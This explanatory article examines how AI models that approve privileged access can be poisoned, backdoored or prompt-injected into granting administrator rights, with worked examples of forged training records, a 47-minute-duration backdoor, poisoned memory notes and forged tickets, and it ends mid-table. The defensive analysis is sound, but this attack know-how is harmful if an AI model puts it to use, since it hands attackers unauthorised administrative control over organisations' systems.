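# Poisoned AI models in privileged access management and the risk of unauthorised administrative access

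## Privileged access and the AI models that help grant it

Privileged access is the right to administer a computer system, for example by creating accounts, changing security settings or reading any data. Privileged access management (PAM) systems store administrator credentials, control who may use them, and record their use. They have traditionally relied on fixed rules and human approvers to decide who gets access. Some products now use an AI model, which may score a request, recommend a decision to a human, or approve or deny the request itself. An access-decision model is any AI model whose output helps determine whether access is granted.

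Such a model saves approvers time but also gives attackers a new target. Poisoning means tampering with what a model learns from or durably relies on. An attacker who poisons the model may not need to steal an administrator's password, because the PAM system could release it to them with a recorded approval. How serious this risk is depends largely on what the model reads and how much its output influences the decision to grant access.

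### What administrator rights allow

Many organisations group their Windows computers into a domain, where the machines share one directory of accounts through Microsoft's Active Directory. By default, members of the Domain Admins group have full rights over every workstation and server in the domain, including the domain controllers, which are the servers that hold the directory.

Permissions on individual objects do not stop an administrator from gaining full control of them. Microsoft's *Privileged Accounts and Groups in Active Directory* describes an object whose permissions let an administrator see very little. Without exploiting a flaw, the administrator can take ownership of the object, a right that comes with membership of the Administrators group, and then rewrite its access list to give administrators full control. Microsoft therefore advises organisations not to use powerful accounts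 for day-to-day work or rely on restricting them, because it "isn't effectively possible to stop a determined user" who holds such credentials.

*Privileged Account Management for the Financial Services Sector*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists data theft, espionage, sabotage, ransom and the bypassing of safety controls as possible damage from the misuse of privileged accounts.

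### How a PAM system works

The vault, an encrypted store for administrator passwords and keys, is at the centre of a PAM system. When an administrator requests a credential, the vault either reveals it or opens a session without showing it. Many systems then change the password so that any copy stops working. When NIST sought products for its guide, it also listed access logging, multifactor authentication (MFA), and command filtering, which allows or blocks particular commands such as disk formatting. Waltermire, Conroy and colleagues (2018) drafted the guide, and NIST stopped work on it in July 2022, but vendors still sell much the same components.

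An approval workflow controls a person's access to the vault. The University of Nebraska's *Secret Server* procedure describes the ordinary human version, for a vault made by Delinea. When someone requests a "secret", meaning a stored credential, the system tells that secret's approvers who wants access, for how long and why. An approver then accepts or refuses the request, sets the duration, and must justify the decision.

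Workflows like this matter more as organisations move to just-in-time access, which grants rights on request for a short period instead of permanently. Palo Alto Networks' *Every Identity Is Privileged. Here’s How You Actually Control It* (2026) explains that an intruder who takes over an account gets exactly the access it holds at that moment, so an account with no permanent rights yields little. But just-in-time access also creates a steady stream of requests that somebody has to answer. Delinea's *Viewing Access Requests* assumes five minutes for each human approval step. At that rate, 600 single-step requests a month take 50 hours of approvers' time, and saving that time is much of the appeal of an AI approver.

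Session monitoring starts once access begins. In November, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview that lets administrators watch and manage privileged sessions and review the recordings. Recordings help investigators afterwards, but monitoring can stop misuse only if somebody is watching and can end the session.

NIST's *Glossary* defines a policy decision point as the component that computes access decisions by evaluating the applicable policies, and a policy enforcement point as the component that carries them out. NIST divides the decision point into an engine, which chooses to grant, deny or revoke access, and an administrator component, which sends the commands that open or close the path to the resource. Policy information points supply the facts and telemetry needed for the decision. In a PAM system, the approval workflow acts as the decision point, and the vault or session gateway acts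 as the enforcement point.

The split between decision and enforcement matters because an enforcement point does not recheck the decisions it carries out. When the decision point issues a grant, which gives a named account a specific right for a specific time, the enforcement point opens the path whether the grant came from a careful human, a sound model or a corrupted one. An AI model can supply a score as an input to the decision, or it can take over part or all of the engine's job.

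### Three kinds of access-decision model

Behavioural risk scorers compare an account's new activity with a baseline, a learned profile of the account's normal behaviour, and return a number or a level such as low, medium or high. Microsoft analyses hundreds of signals during each sign-in to its Entra identity service and calculates a risk level, which represents the probability that the request is not authorised. Access policies can then use that level.

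A scorer usually affects access indirectly. Microsoft's *Configure ID Protection-based approvals for access package requests in Entitlement Management (Preview)* explains how a score enters a workflow. When a user requests an access package, which is a bundle of rights, the system looks up the user's risk level. If the level matches a threshold set by an administrator, the request goes first to people with the Security Administrator role. If they refuse, the request ends, and if they approve, it continues to the usual approvers. If nobody acts within 14 days, the system refuses it. The score can't approve a request, but a low score means that the security reviewers never see it, so an attacker who can keep the score low avoids their review without changing the workflow.

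*Machine Learning in Access Control* (Nobi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes the general approach, in which engineers train a classifier on logs, access history or existing permissions and then use it to decide new requests. The classifier takes attributes such as the requester's department and the type of resource, and outputs grant or deny, often based on a probability. In most of these research designs, the classifier replaces the written policy and so has full authority over access decisions.

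A second survey with the same title, *Machine Learning in Access Control* (2022), covers EPDE-ML, a design by Liu and colleagues that uses a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. On access records from Amazon employees, it reached 92.6 per cent accuracy and took about 0.115 seconds to decide, regardless of the policy's size. However, most of the decisions in the Amazon data are approvals, so a model can achieve high accuracy even if it is poor at identifying requests that should be denied. If 19 in 20 records were approvals, a model that approved every request would be 95 per cent accurate.

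EPDE-ML also reached 0.975 on a better measure, the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen approved request above a randomly chosen refused one. A model that approved everything would score only 0.5. But Cappelletti and colleagues got only about 50 per cent accuracy from several classifiers on Amazon data, which the survey attributes to the sparse records. The two groups probably prepared the data differently. Neither result is a good guide to how a classifier would do on another organisation's administrator requests.

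Language-model approvers read an access request, the stated reason and supporting documents, then return a verdict with a written explanation. They can be set to recommend mode, in which the model advises a human approver, or decide mode, in which its answer is final.

The evidence for AI models that help grant privileged access is still thin. In *LLMAC*, Zisad and Ragib Hasan (2026) fine-tuned the small open model Mistral 7B on 10,000 synthetic requests to a homework system with seven access policies, one of which forbids grading before two reviews exist. The model gave the right answer 98.5 per cent of the time, against 58.5 per cent for rules that look at attributes and 14.5 per cent for rules that look only at job roles. Random guessing would get about half of a balanced set of allow-or-deny questions right, so the 14.5 per cent probably reflects a baseline that could not express the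 policies at all. More importantly, Zisad and Hasan computed every correct label from the policies. Ordinary code could therefore already answer each request perfectly, and the model learned to imitate that code with about 15 errors per thousand requests. The test did not measure how well such a model judges ambiguous human requests.

The three overlap. LLMAC is a language model trained like a classifier, and a language-model approver may take a behavioural risk score as an input.

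### One request, seen three ways

In an invented example, a contractor maintains backup software for a mid-sized company. At ten on a Tuesday morning, the contractor's account requests two hours' use of a domain administrator password from the vault. The reason given is that last night's backup of two domain controllers failed, and the request cites ticket 4127 in the company's helpdesk system.

| Kind of model | What reaches it | What it might return |
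|---|---|---|
| Behavioural risk scorer | Usual city, usual hour, MFA used, fourth vault request this week | Risk level: low |
| Classifier trained on past decisions | Contractor, backup team, domain administrator credential, two hours | Probability of approval: 0.92 |
| Language-model approver | The typed reason, the text of ticket 4127, the duration, the risk level | Approve, with an explanation |

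The scorer compares the account's current activity with its past activity. Suppose the account has averaged three vault requests a week, with a standard deviation of one. A fourth request in a week is (4 − 3) / 1 = 1 standard deviation above the average, which is unremarkable. A fifteenth would be 12 standard deviations above it. Real products combine many such signals, but the principle is the same, and it doesn't take the reason or the ticket into account.

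The classifier compares the request with other people's requests. If human approvers accepted 46 of the last 50 requests with these attributes, a simple model estimates the probability of approval as 46 / 50 = 0.92. This is above the approval threshold of 0.90, so the request is approved. If they had accepted only 44, the estimate would be 0.88 and the request would not be approved.

Only the language model could notice that ticket 4127 is really about a broken printer, because it reads the ticket's text. That also makes it the most exposed to whatever someone has written there.

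None of the three can observe whether the contractor is the person at the keyboard or whether a backup failed. They have only the records that other systems and people produce.

### Delinea's Iris Approver

Delinea sells a language-model approver called Iris Approver, which it describes as an AI agent that automates approvals in Secret Server. The company lists it as generally available except to customers in its Canada region and those on systems that comply with FedRAMP, the US government's cloud security programme.

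The contractor would submit the request in Secret Server with a justification and the ticket number. Iris Approver then assesses the requester's risk level, the length of access and whether the stated reason is appropriate. If the customer has connected a ticket system, Iris Approver also retrieves ticket 4127 and compares the ticket's text with the stated reason. It then approves or denies the request, or passes a recommendation to a human approver.

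Delinea's *Configuring Iris Approver* shows where each of these checks gets its data. The user's risk level comes from Delinea's own analytics. The requester writes the duration and justification in the request. The ticket comes from Zendesk, ServiceNow or Jira Service Management through a connector. The risk, duration and justification checks are on by default, and the ticket check is added once the customer enables a Zendesk or ServiceNow connector. A further check, on whether the user recently logged in with MFA, is off by default and does not work for people who sign in through an outside identity provider such as Okta or Microsoft's Entra ID.

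Administrators can add their own checks in plain English. One of Delinea's examples refuses any request whose author also opened the ticket. The default checks would not specifically look for this if the contractor had opened ticket 4127. Other examples loosen the process, such as one that tells the model to skip every other condition and always approve when both the secret and the user are low risk. Delinea calls custom checks experimental and warns of unexpected results.

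A profile consists of a set of checks and a mode. The platform creates a service account for each profile, and an administrator adds that account to a workflow as an approver. The workflow then treats the model like any other approver. In decide mode, the model can be the only approver. In recommend mode, Delinea advises putting human approvers in the steps after the model, because a workflow that ends with the model will treat its recommendation as a final decision.

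The record of each evaluation contains the reason for the request, the duration, the decision, a checklist of passes and failures with the data behind each, and a written account of the reasoning. Delinea also promises that Iris Approver will not grant more than the user asked for. This restricts access when someone asks to read one database, but it does little when someone asks for a domain administrator password, because that request already covers nearly everything.

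Iris Approver uses Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted service for OpenAI's models, so the model does not run on the customer's machines. It processes requests in the United States or the European Union. Delinea says that this processing is stateless, that Azure deletes the request data once processing finishes, and that Delinea will not train AI models on customer data without specific prior written permission.

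If that holds, an attacker inside one customer's network cannot retrain the model by sending it bad requests. That protection may not extend to the risk level, because Delinea's checks include deviations from the user's baseline, which comes from past behaviour. In an earlier private-preview version, users could also mark a decision with a thumbs up or a flag, and Delinea used these marks to improve accuracy over time. The current product overview does not mention this feedback.

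Delinea gives conflicting guidance on how much authority the model should have. In its safety statement, it calls for a "human on the loop" and makes the customer responsible for every decision. But its dashboard presents the split between the two modes as a sign of "maturity in moving profiles from Recommend to Decide mode". A customer who follows the dashboard will gradually let the model make more of the final decisions.

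### What Okta, Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft offer

Other large vendors have announced more cautious approaches to approvals. Okta (2026) said in September that it would add Intelligent Request Recommendations, with early access planned by the fourth quarter. The feature advises human approvers using request history, usage patterns and the sensitivity of the resource, and Okta says it can also help automate low-risk requests. It is part of Okta's governance product, which handles access across an organisation generally, not its separate privileged access product.

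Palo Alto Networks, which owns the PAM company CyberArk, made its Idira Modern PAM generally available in August 2026. The company says the product's AI examines the accounts and rights that the system discovers and returns prioritised recommendations, which remediation agents act on. It presents this mainly as a way to find and reduce excessive access. A corrupted model could still do harm here, for example by leaving a dangerous right in place, but that is a different failure from approving a bad request.

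Microsoft's November preview includes a feature that uses AI to recommend the least-privileged role for a task to the person requesting access, not the approver. In December, Microsoft (2026) also released a generally available feature that lets customers run their own checks while a user activates a privileged role. A customer could in principle use an AI model for such a check.

Microsoft also introduced, and later withdrew, a tool closer to an approver. Its Access Review Agent advised people who periodically review whether colleagues should keep their access. According to Microsoft, a deterministic scoring mechanism produced each recommendation to approve or deny, and a language model wrote the justification and handled the conversation with the reviewer. Decisions from earlier reviews were among the signals that influenced new recommendations.

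Microsoft announced that it would remove the preview on 27 March 2026, citing customer feedback. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), an independent tracker, recorded that the preview's help pages were deleted on 1 April. The agent never supported reviews of Entra roles, Azure resource roles or groups under Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management, so it did not advise on who should keep the strongest administrator roles.

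## What a poisoned access decision is and how it becomes administrative control

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines poisoning as an attack on a model during its training stage. The attacker may insert or change training examples (data poisoning) or alter the model or its training process directly (model poisoning).

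This definition covers a classifier trained on old approvals and a baseline that updates every day, because updating is a kind of training. It doesn't cover a note that a language model keeps between requests, even though someone who corrupts the note can change every later decision that draws on it without touching the training. For access decisions, it is more useful to define poisoning as deliberately corrupting what a model learns from or durably relies on, so that its later decisions change.

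Availability poisoning makes a model worse at everything, for example causing it to refuse legitimate administrators. Targeted poisoning changes its decisions on a few chosen requests. A backdoor changes its decisions only when a request contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase in the stated reason. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later input. In an access system, controlling the input is easy because the requester writes the reason.

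### Telling poisoning apart from other failures

Comparing the live model with a hypothetical clean copy distinguishes poisoning from most other causes of a wrong approval. The clean copy has the same design and settings, but nobody has tampered with its training data or memory. If it would also approve the request that the live model wrongly approved, the fault lies in the request or in the systems around the model. If it would not, somebody has probably corrupted what the live model learned or stored.

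| Failure | What changes | Would a clean copy also approve? | First repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data, feedback, memory or the model itself | No | Restore the model and its data |
| Evasion | The details of one request | Yes | Refuse the request and check its details |
| Prompt injection | Text the model reads, which now contains an instruction | Yes, if it reads the same text | Remove the text |
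| Stolen credentials | Who controls a genuine account | Yes, because the request looks normal | Lock the account |
| Hacked server | The software that passes on the decision | Perhaps not, but its answer no longer counts | Rebuild the server |
| Misconfiguration | A setting, through an honest mistake | Yes, with the same setting | Correct the setting |

Prompt injection works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues call an injection direct when the model's own user supplies the instruction, and indirect when the instruction arrives in a document or other resource that the model reads. An instruction typed into the reason for a request would be direct, and one someone else planted in a helpdesk ticket would be indirect.

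*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), NIST's guidance on designing networks that trust no account or device automatically, notes that an attacker with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account can reach. The attacker doesn't need a poisoned model to use that access. A poisoned model matters more when the stolen account has few rights, because it can give the account new ones.

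The line between poisoning and a hacked server is less clear. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to ordinary cybersecurity. But an intruder who breaks into a server and replaces the model file with a corrupted one has both hacked the server and poisoned the model. Rebuilding the server would not remove the poisoning if the same corrupted file were then reinstalled.

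### Three hard cases

Suppose an attacker controls the contractor's account in the running example and has forged ticket 4127, which describes a backup failure that never happened. The model reads the ticket once and approves the request. This is closest to evasion, not poisoning, because a clean copy of the model would have approved the request too. However, if the system saves the approval as an example of a good decision and later trains on it, the forgery starts to affect requests that never mention ticket 4127, and an attacker who planned this has poisoned the model.

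Now suppose that the model keeps notes, and the attacker gets it to store one stating that the backup team has standing permission to use domain administrator passwords. The model's parameters stay the same, but the note can influence every later request from that team. This is poisoning on the wider definition, but Vassilev and colleagues would classify it differently, because they treat the poisoning of a knowledge base (a store of documents that a language model searches before it answers) as indirect prompt injection. One attack they describe, Phantom, needs only one planted document.

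A security team that labels the false note as prompt injection may filter incoming text but never inspect what the model has already stored. Delinea describes the processing behind its Iris Approver as stateless, so this case concerns products that do keep a memory.

The last case has no attacker. In the running example, the classifier only just approved the contractor's request. With two fewer approvals among the 50 past requests, its estimate would have fallen below the threshold. If two of those approvals were careless, they changed how the model treats every similar request.

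Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that arise without an adversary, so a model trained honestly on careless approvals is flawed but not poisoned. An attacker can still exploit it. If a bribed approver had let the same two requests through on purpose, it would be poisoning, even though all 50 records would be identical. Because the training data doesn't show intent, an investigator would need other evidence, such as payments or messages, to tell the cases apart.

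### The argument in five premises

The case for worrying about poisoned access decisions has five premises:

1. Access-decision models influence which grants people receive.
2. People with fewer rights can influence those models.
3. An attacker can aim that influence at particular requests and keep it hidden.
4. The PAM system carries out the bad grant.
5. The attacker can turn temporary rights into lasting ones.

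The full attack must succeed at all five stages. In a hypothetical example, a company's model makes final decisions and its vault always obeys them, so the first and fourth stages are certain. The company estimates that an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of influencing the model, a 40 per cent chance of doing so precisely and unnoticed if that succeeds, and then a 50 per cent chance of making the access last. The chance of complete success is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. Halving any one of these chances halves the total, so the company can reduce the risk without stopping the attacker at every stage.

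Repeated attempts increase the attacker's chance of success. If ten attempts were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Real attempts would be less independent, because a control that stops one will often stop the next.

### How much models influence grants

Some products give models this influence. Iris Approver can be the only approver in a workflow, and Microsoft's risk levels can determine whether a security reviewer sees a request. Rose and colleagues noted in 2020 that organisations were deploying AI and other software agents to manage security, and that these agents sometimes dealt with the policy engine in place of a human administrator.

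Okta's planned feature mainly advises human approvers, and Microsoft's role recommendations go to the requester, so these products don't support sweeping claims about the industry. The risk remains for a company that has already put its own AI approver in decide mode.

An organisation could measure how much its access decisions depend on the model by counting how many of, say, 600 monthly requests the model decides alone, and how often human approvers go against its recommendation on the rest. High agreement wouldn't prove that approvers defer to the model, since it may simply be right. To test for deference, the organisation would also have to include some deliberately wrong recommendations, with no real access attached, and count how many the approvers accept.

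### Who can influence the models

People without administrator rights produce much of the data these models use, including the reasons given for access requests and the activity used to set baselines. Approvers' decisions may also become training examples.

But a model does not necessarily learn from what it reads. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning attacks "difficult to mount in the real world" because they require control over training. If a vendor keeps a promise like Delinea's not to train on customer data without permission, and the product has no memory or baseline, a dishonest requester can corrupt one decision but cannot poison the model.

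The real attacks that Vassilev and colleagues list show how outsiders have got past this obstacle:

- In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter that learned from its conversations. Users poisoned it in under 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down.
- At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that their other malicious messages would get through.
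- On VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, attackers submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, which led to its misclassification.

All three systems kept learning from material that outsiders could send, so attackers did not have to break in. The Gmail attack would not work unchanged against a PAM system, because an employee who filed millions of access requests would attract attention. But a company's access history is tiny compared with Gmail's traffic, and in the running example two records out of 50 were enough to change the outcome.

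The three systems are evidence that people can poison a model that learns from its users, but none was an access system, so they don't show that anyone has poisoned a PAM product.

The deciding evidence for a particular product would be a list of everything the model learns from or stores, and who can write to each item. A tester could then use an ordinary account to add harmless, labelled records and check whether later access decisions change.

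### Whether the influence can be precise and hidden

Vassilev and colleagues explain that availability attacks usually show up in standard performance measures because they make the model much worse overall. A targeted attack need not reduce overall performance much. Suppose the company handles 7,200 requests a year, of which 50 come from backup contractors who want domain administrator passwords. If poisoning makes the model get all 50 wrong when it previously got them right, and changes nothing else, its accuracy falls by only 50 / 7,200, or about 0.7 percentage points.

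It is uncertain whether attackers could do this in practice. Much of the research concerns images, where an attacker can adjust thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see. An access record has only a handful of fields, and a value such as "backup team" cannot be changed by a tiny amount. Vassilev and colleagues report that, with one exception, researchers have tested the main targeted attacks only on images. The exception requires control of a large fraction of the training set.

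Subpopulation poisoning is a closer match. It targets a whole group of similar records, and researchers have used it on tables and text as well as images. The attacker needs little knowledge of the model, and the number of poisoned records needed grows with the size of the group. Backup contractors requesting domain administrator passwords are a small group of this kind. These attacks are also difficult to defend against, and Vassilev and colleagues cite an impossibility result by Jagielski and colleagues.

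The attack works on tables and text by flipping labels. But in access records the label is the approver's decision, which a requester doesn't control. A requester would have to find a lenient approver, deceive an approver or take over an approver's account. So the strength of this premise depends heavily on how easily someone can obtain a few undeserved approvals and get them into the training data.

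The best evidence would come from an experiment on a copy of a real product. Testers would poison a known number of records, count how many of the chosen requests the model then approved, and check whether the company's normal monitoring detected the attack.

### Whether the system carries out the bad grant

Rose and colleagues discuss how the decision process can be subverted. In their design, both parts of the decision point, the policy engine and the policy administrator, must approve every connection to a resource and, where necessary, configure it. They warn that a human administrator who can edit the engine's rules may make unapproved changes or mistakes, and that a compromised policy administrator component could open access that the organisation would otherwise refuse. They advise organisations to configure and monitor both components properly, and to log and audit every configuration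 change.

That advice is sound, but it addresses altered rules and compromised components. A poisoned model can produce the same bad grant without any change to the company's rules, so nothing would appear in the log of configuration changes.

Rose and colleagues treat AI and other software agents as a separate threat. The biggest risk they see is ordinary error, in which an agent mistakes harmless activity for an attack or an attack for normal activity. They also warn that an attacker could trick an agent into giving them greater access or performing a task they aren't authorised to perform. How agents should prove their identity was unresolved in 2020. An agent might need only an API key (a stored string that identifies a program) where a human would need MFA, and anyone who stole the key could impersonate the agent.

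An attacker who could sign in as the service account behind an Iris Approver profile might be able to approve requests themselves. The record could then look like a bad decision by the AI model, even though the model had made no decision.

Other controls may still stop the grant or limit its use. A PAM system can demand MFA and block dangerous commands. Rose and colleagues also describe a contextual trust algorithm, which can refuse access that doesn't fit an account's usual behaviour. However, MFA does not stop an insider who signs in as themselves, and the contextual algorithm may be the component that the attacker has poisoned. Poisoning the model does not affect a fixed rule that runs outside it, such as one that bars contractors from ever receiving domain administrator passwords.

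So the premise holds only where the model's approval is final, with no independent rule that would refuse the request. It is also the easiest of the five to check. In a test environment, an engineer can replace the model's answer with "approve" on a request that should fail, and see whether anything blocks it.

### From a two-hour grant to lasting control

Suppose the poisoned model approves the contractor's request at 10:00 and the grant expires at 12:00. At noon the vault closes the session and changes the domain administrator password, but it doesn't undo what the attacker did in those two hours.

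If the attacker creates a new administrator account at 10:20, it has its own password that the vault did not issue and has no record of. Servers also hold other secrets, such as passwords for automated services, encryption keys and access tokens, and an attacker who copies these can use each one until somebody changes it. The attacker can also change policy, for instance by adding an ordinary account to a powerful group or weakening a security setting, so that the organisation's own rules permit the attacker's access.

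Shortening grants gives limited protection here because the attacker may need only one such change. If each change takes five minutes, a two-hour grant leaves time for 24 and a half-hour grant still leaves time for six.

If the company trains its own classifier on a server in the domain, an attacker who has become a domain administrator can also take control of that server and edit the training records or replace the model file. The attacker then no longer needs to collect undeserved approvals one at a time. If the company later finds and deletes the extra accounts but keeps the model, the attacker could request access again and receive it.

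A hosted model, such as the one behind Iris Approver, is harder to reach because rights over the customer's domain don't extend to Microsoft's cloud. But the attacker could take over the workstation of an employee who manages the PAM system or the helpdesk, and then edit tickets or add a lenient custom check. Adding the check would be configuration tampering rather than poisoning, though the next bad request would still be approved.

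One objection is that this behaviour is easy to detect. A company can set an alert for every new member of the Domain Admins group, and investigators can use the session recording to identify what to undo. If the security team reacts within minutes, the attacker may not keep anything. Another objection is that the problem isn't specific to AI, because a tired human who approves the wrong request grants the same rights.

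The second objection is largely correct, so lasting control is a reason to protect every privileged grant, whoever approves it. But a tired approver who makes one mistake may do better the next day, while a poisoned model can approve every matching request until somebody repairs it. If the attacker also gains access to the model's data, one bad grant can make the next more likely.

An exercise could show how well a company would cope with a poisoned access decision. An authorised tester receives a two-hour grant and makes a few agreed, harmless changes. One minute after the grant expires, the company checks which changes still give access, then measures how long the security team takes to find them.

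### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. They used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives Binance's account of the preceding months. In June an engineer who worked on Binance's wallet systems clicked a malicious search advertisement and installed a fake version of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the related credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what jobs the engineer and his colleagues did.

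In September someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer through a genuine job-hunting platform. At the end of a second interview, the attackers told this engineer to download an "assignment", which installed malware on his work computer. On 20 October they used that computer to reach the internal AI tool, then used the tool to compromise the computers of the first engineer and a third engineer.

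The first engineer's computer stored a token that let anyone who had it deploy containers, which are packaged programs, on Binance's systems. On 29 October the attackers logged on to the third engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials to deploy a container, and ran a malicious script. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, Binance's wallets sent them 233.46 million XRP, about 970,500 SOL and 44.2 million OP, three kinds of cryptocurrency.

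An AI tool was clearly part of the route, and a security expert in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* treats that as a central lesson of the theft. But Muncaster doesn't explain how the tool let the attackers move from one computer to two others. They may have tricked it, used access that the second engineer already had, or exploited an ordinary software flaw. Nothing in the account suggests that they corrupted the tool's training data, memory or model. Muncaster also doesn't describe the tool as approving access requests.

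Binance's repairs don't show whether the attackers poisoned the AI tool. The company rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the tool had too much access, but a company might do the same after any of these attacks. Binance also revoked the affected engineers' credentials and tokens, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (Cabral, 2026). To call the theft poisoning, investigators would have to show that the attackers changed something the tool learned from or stored, and that this change altered what the tool later did.

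The theft is better evidence about copied secrets. Binance had already changed the first engineer's credentials in June, but in October his computer again held a token useful to the attackers. They could have had it for up to nine days before using it.

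## Corrupting training data, feedback and supplied models

An access classifier learns from a table of past decisions, so anyone who can change that table can influence the classifier's later decisions. *Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control* (Nobi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical format. Each record identifies a user and a resource, lists facts about both, and ends with a 1 for each operation the user may perform and a 0 for each one they may not. One sample record lists eight facts each for user 1011 and resource 2021 and ends with 1 1 0 1, which means the user may perform the first, second and fourth operations on the resource but not the third.

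During training, software runs each record through the model, compares the model's answer with the recorded outcome, and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to reduce the total error. If someone has slipped false records into the table, the total has two parts:

total error = error on genuine records + error on false records

The training software can't distinguish the error on genuine records from the error on false ones, so it reduces the total. The model therefore learns from the false records too, especially where doing so adds little error on the genuine ones.

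### Changing the recorded outcomes

In label flipping, an attacker changes the recorded outcomes in the training data and leaves the rest of each record unchanged. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, cites work in which relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate made a spam filter much worse at catching spam. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (2024) considers an attacker who knows the model and its training data and looks for the labels that would do the most damage if changed. In the training data for an access-decision model, changing refusals to grants makes the model more likely to approve similar requests, including those from people unconnected to the attacker.

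The number of false labels an attacker needs depends on how consistent the genuine decisions were. In the contractor example, 44 approvals in 50 decisions give an estimate of 0.88, just below the 0.90 threshold. An attacker who can edit the table needs to change only two refusals to approvals. An attacker who can only add records needs eleven extra approvals, which raise the estimate to 55/61, or just over 0.90.

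If approvers had accepted only 5 of the 50, the attacker would have to change 41 records or add 401. False labels work best on requests that were already close to approval. To get approval for a request that people almost always refuse, an attacker does better to find a combination of facts that rarely appears in genuine records.

### A backdoor in 12,000 records

Suppose a company receives 600 requests a month and trains its classifier on 20 months of them, or 12,000 records. An attacker in the facilities department wants a domain administrator password, which approvers would normally refuse. The attacker inserts 60 forged records into the training table, each showing a facilities employee who asked for exactly 47 minutes of access and received it. The forgeries make up about 0.5 per cent of the resulting 12,060 records.

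To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the model uses only department and duration and estimates the chance of approval by counting matching records.

| Request | Approved before the forgeries | Approved after |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities, any other duration | 12 of 237 (5%) | 12 of 237 (5%) |
| Any other department, 47 minutes | 96 of 117 (82%) | 96 of 117 (82%) |
| Facilities, 47 minutes | 0 of 3 (0%) | 60 of 63 (95%) |

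The attacker now requests use of the password for 47 minutes. The estimate is 0.95, so the classifier approves the request. It still refuses other employees in the facilities department and treats other departments as it did before.

The attack works only if the model can combine department and duration. Taken separately, the approval rates are 24 per cent for facilities employees (72 of 300 cases) and 87 per cent for 47-minute requests (156 of 180), both below the threshold. A decision tree can split the records by department and then by duration, so it can learn the combination. Real models also draw on similar records, so an attacker may need more forgeries than a simple count suggests.

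Ordinary accuracy again barely changes, because the combination appears in only 3 of the 12,000 genuine records. A test on 2,000 new genuine requests would contain it about 0.5 times on average. If the clean model got 1,900 of them right, the poisoned model would probably get 1,899 or 1,900.

Testing on records taken from the poisoned table could be even less helpful. If the company set aside a sixth of the 12,060 records for testing, about ten of the test records would be forgeries. The model would approve these requests, and the test would count each approval as correct because the forged records also list the requests as granted.

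### Evidence from faces and tables

Researchers have studied this kind of attack on security systems since at least 2017. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) imagined a company that replaces its staff badges with face recognition. They added about 50 poisoned images to a training set of around 600,000, so that a face with a chosen pattern, such as a particular pair of glasses, would pass as someone else's. The attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, although the attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data. They concluded that one dishonest member of the team collecting the data would be enough to carry out the attack.

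Access records lack the small, adjustable details of an image, but Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) overcome this problem for tables in *CatBack*. They convert each category into a number based on how common it is, with 0 for the most common and values nearer 1 for rarer ones. They then train their own model, find the records it places closest to the outcome they want, and calculate a single set of changes that leads the model to give such records that outcome. They apply those changes to part of the training data, label the altered records with the desired outcome, and convert the numbers back into categories.

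The attack reached success rates of up to 100 per cent on five benchmark datasets. It worked on several types of model, including XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, and on models trained by Google's commercial Vertex AI service. However, Tajalli and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to the training data, so their results apply more to a dishonest data engineer than to an employee who can only submit requests.

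### Why more genuine data may not help

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean data made a backdoor stronger, so a company cannot assume that thousands of genuine records will cancel the effect of a few false ones.

In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained a small classifier on images of handwritten digits. The training data included 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, all wrongly labelled as 7, as well as correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When the researchers put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the model classified them as 7 only 9.8 per cent of the time. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent. The classifier almost never made this mistake on images without the patch.

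They explain the effect with a simple regression model, which can be reduced to two weights, one for the kind of example and one for the trigger. The poisoned examples always contain both, so they show only that

kind + trigger = 1

Many pairs of weights fit this equation, and training that favours small weights tends to attribute the false label to the kind of example. Clean examples of the same kind have neither the trigger nor the false label, so the weight for kind must be 0 and the trigger's weight must be 1.

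In the invented company, the 237 genuine facilities requests with other durations are the clean examples. From them, the model learns that working in facilities is not a reason to approve a request, so it links the forged grants to their 47-minute duration instead. Somebody who trained a test model on the 60 forgeries alone might not see the backdoor.

Clean data doesn't always have this effect. Clarke and colleagues found that the effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and that unrelated examples weakened it. In their main experiment, a backdoor also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, no matter how much clean data they added.

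### Who could write the records

Sixty forgeries spread over 20 months is three a month. Several kinds of people could produce them, with different amounts of effort.

| Person or account | What they can write | How they could produce false grants |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | Outcomes of real requests | Approve about three undeserved requests a month |
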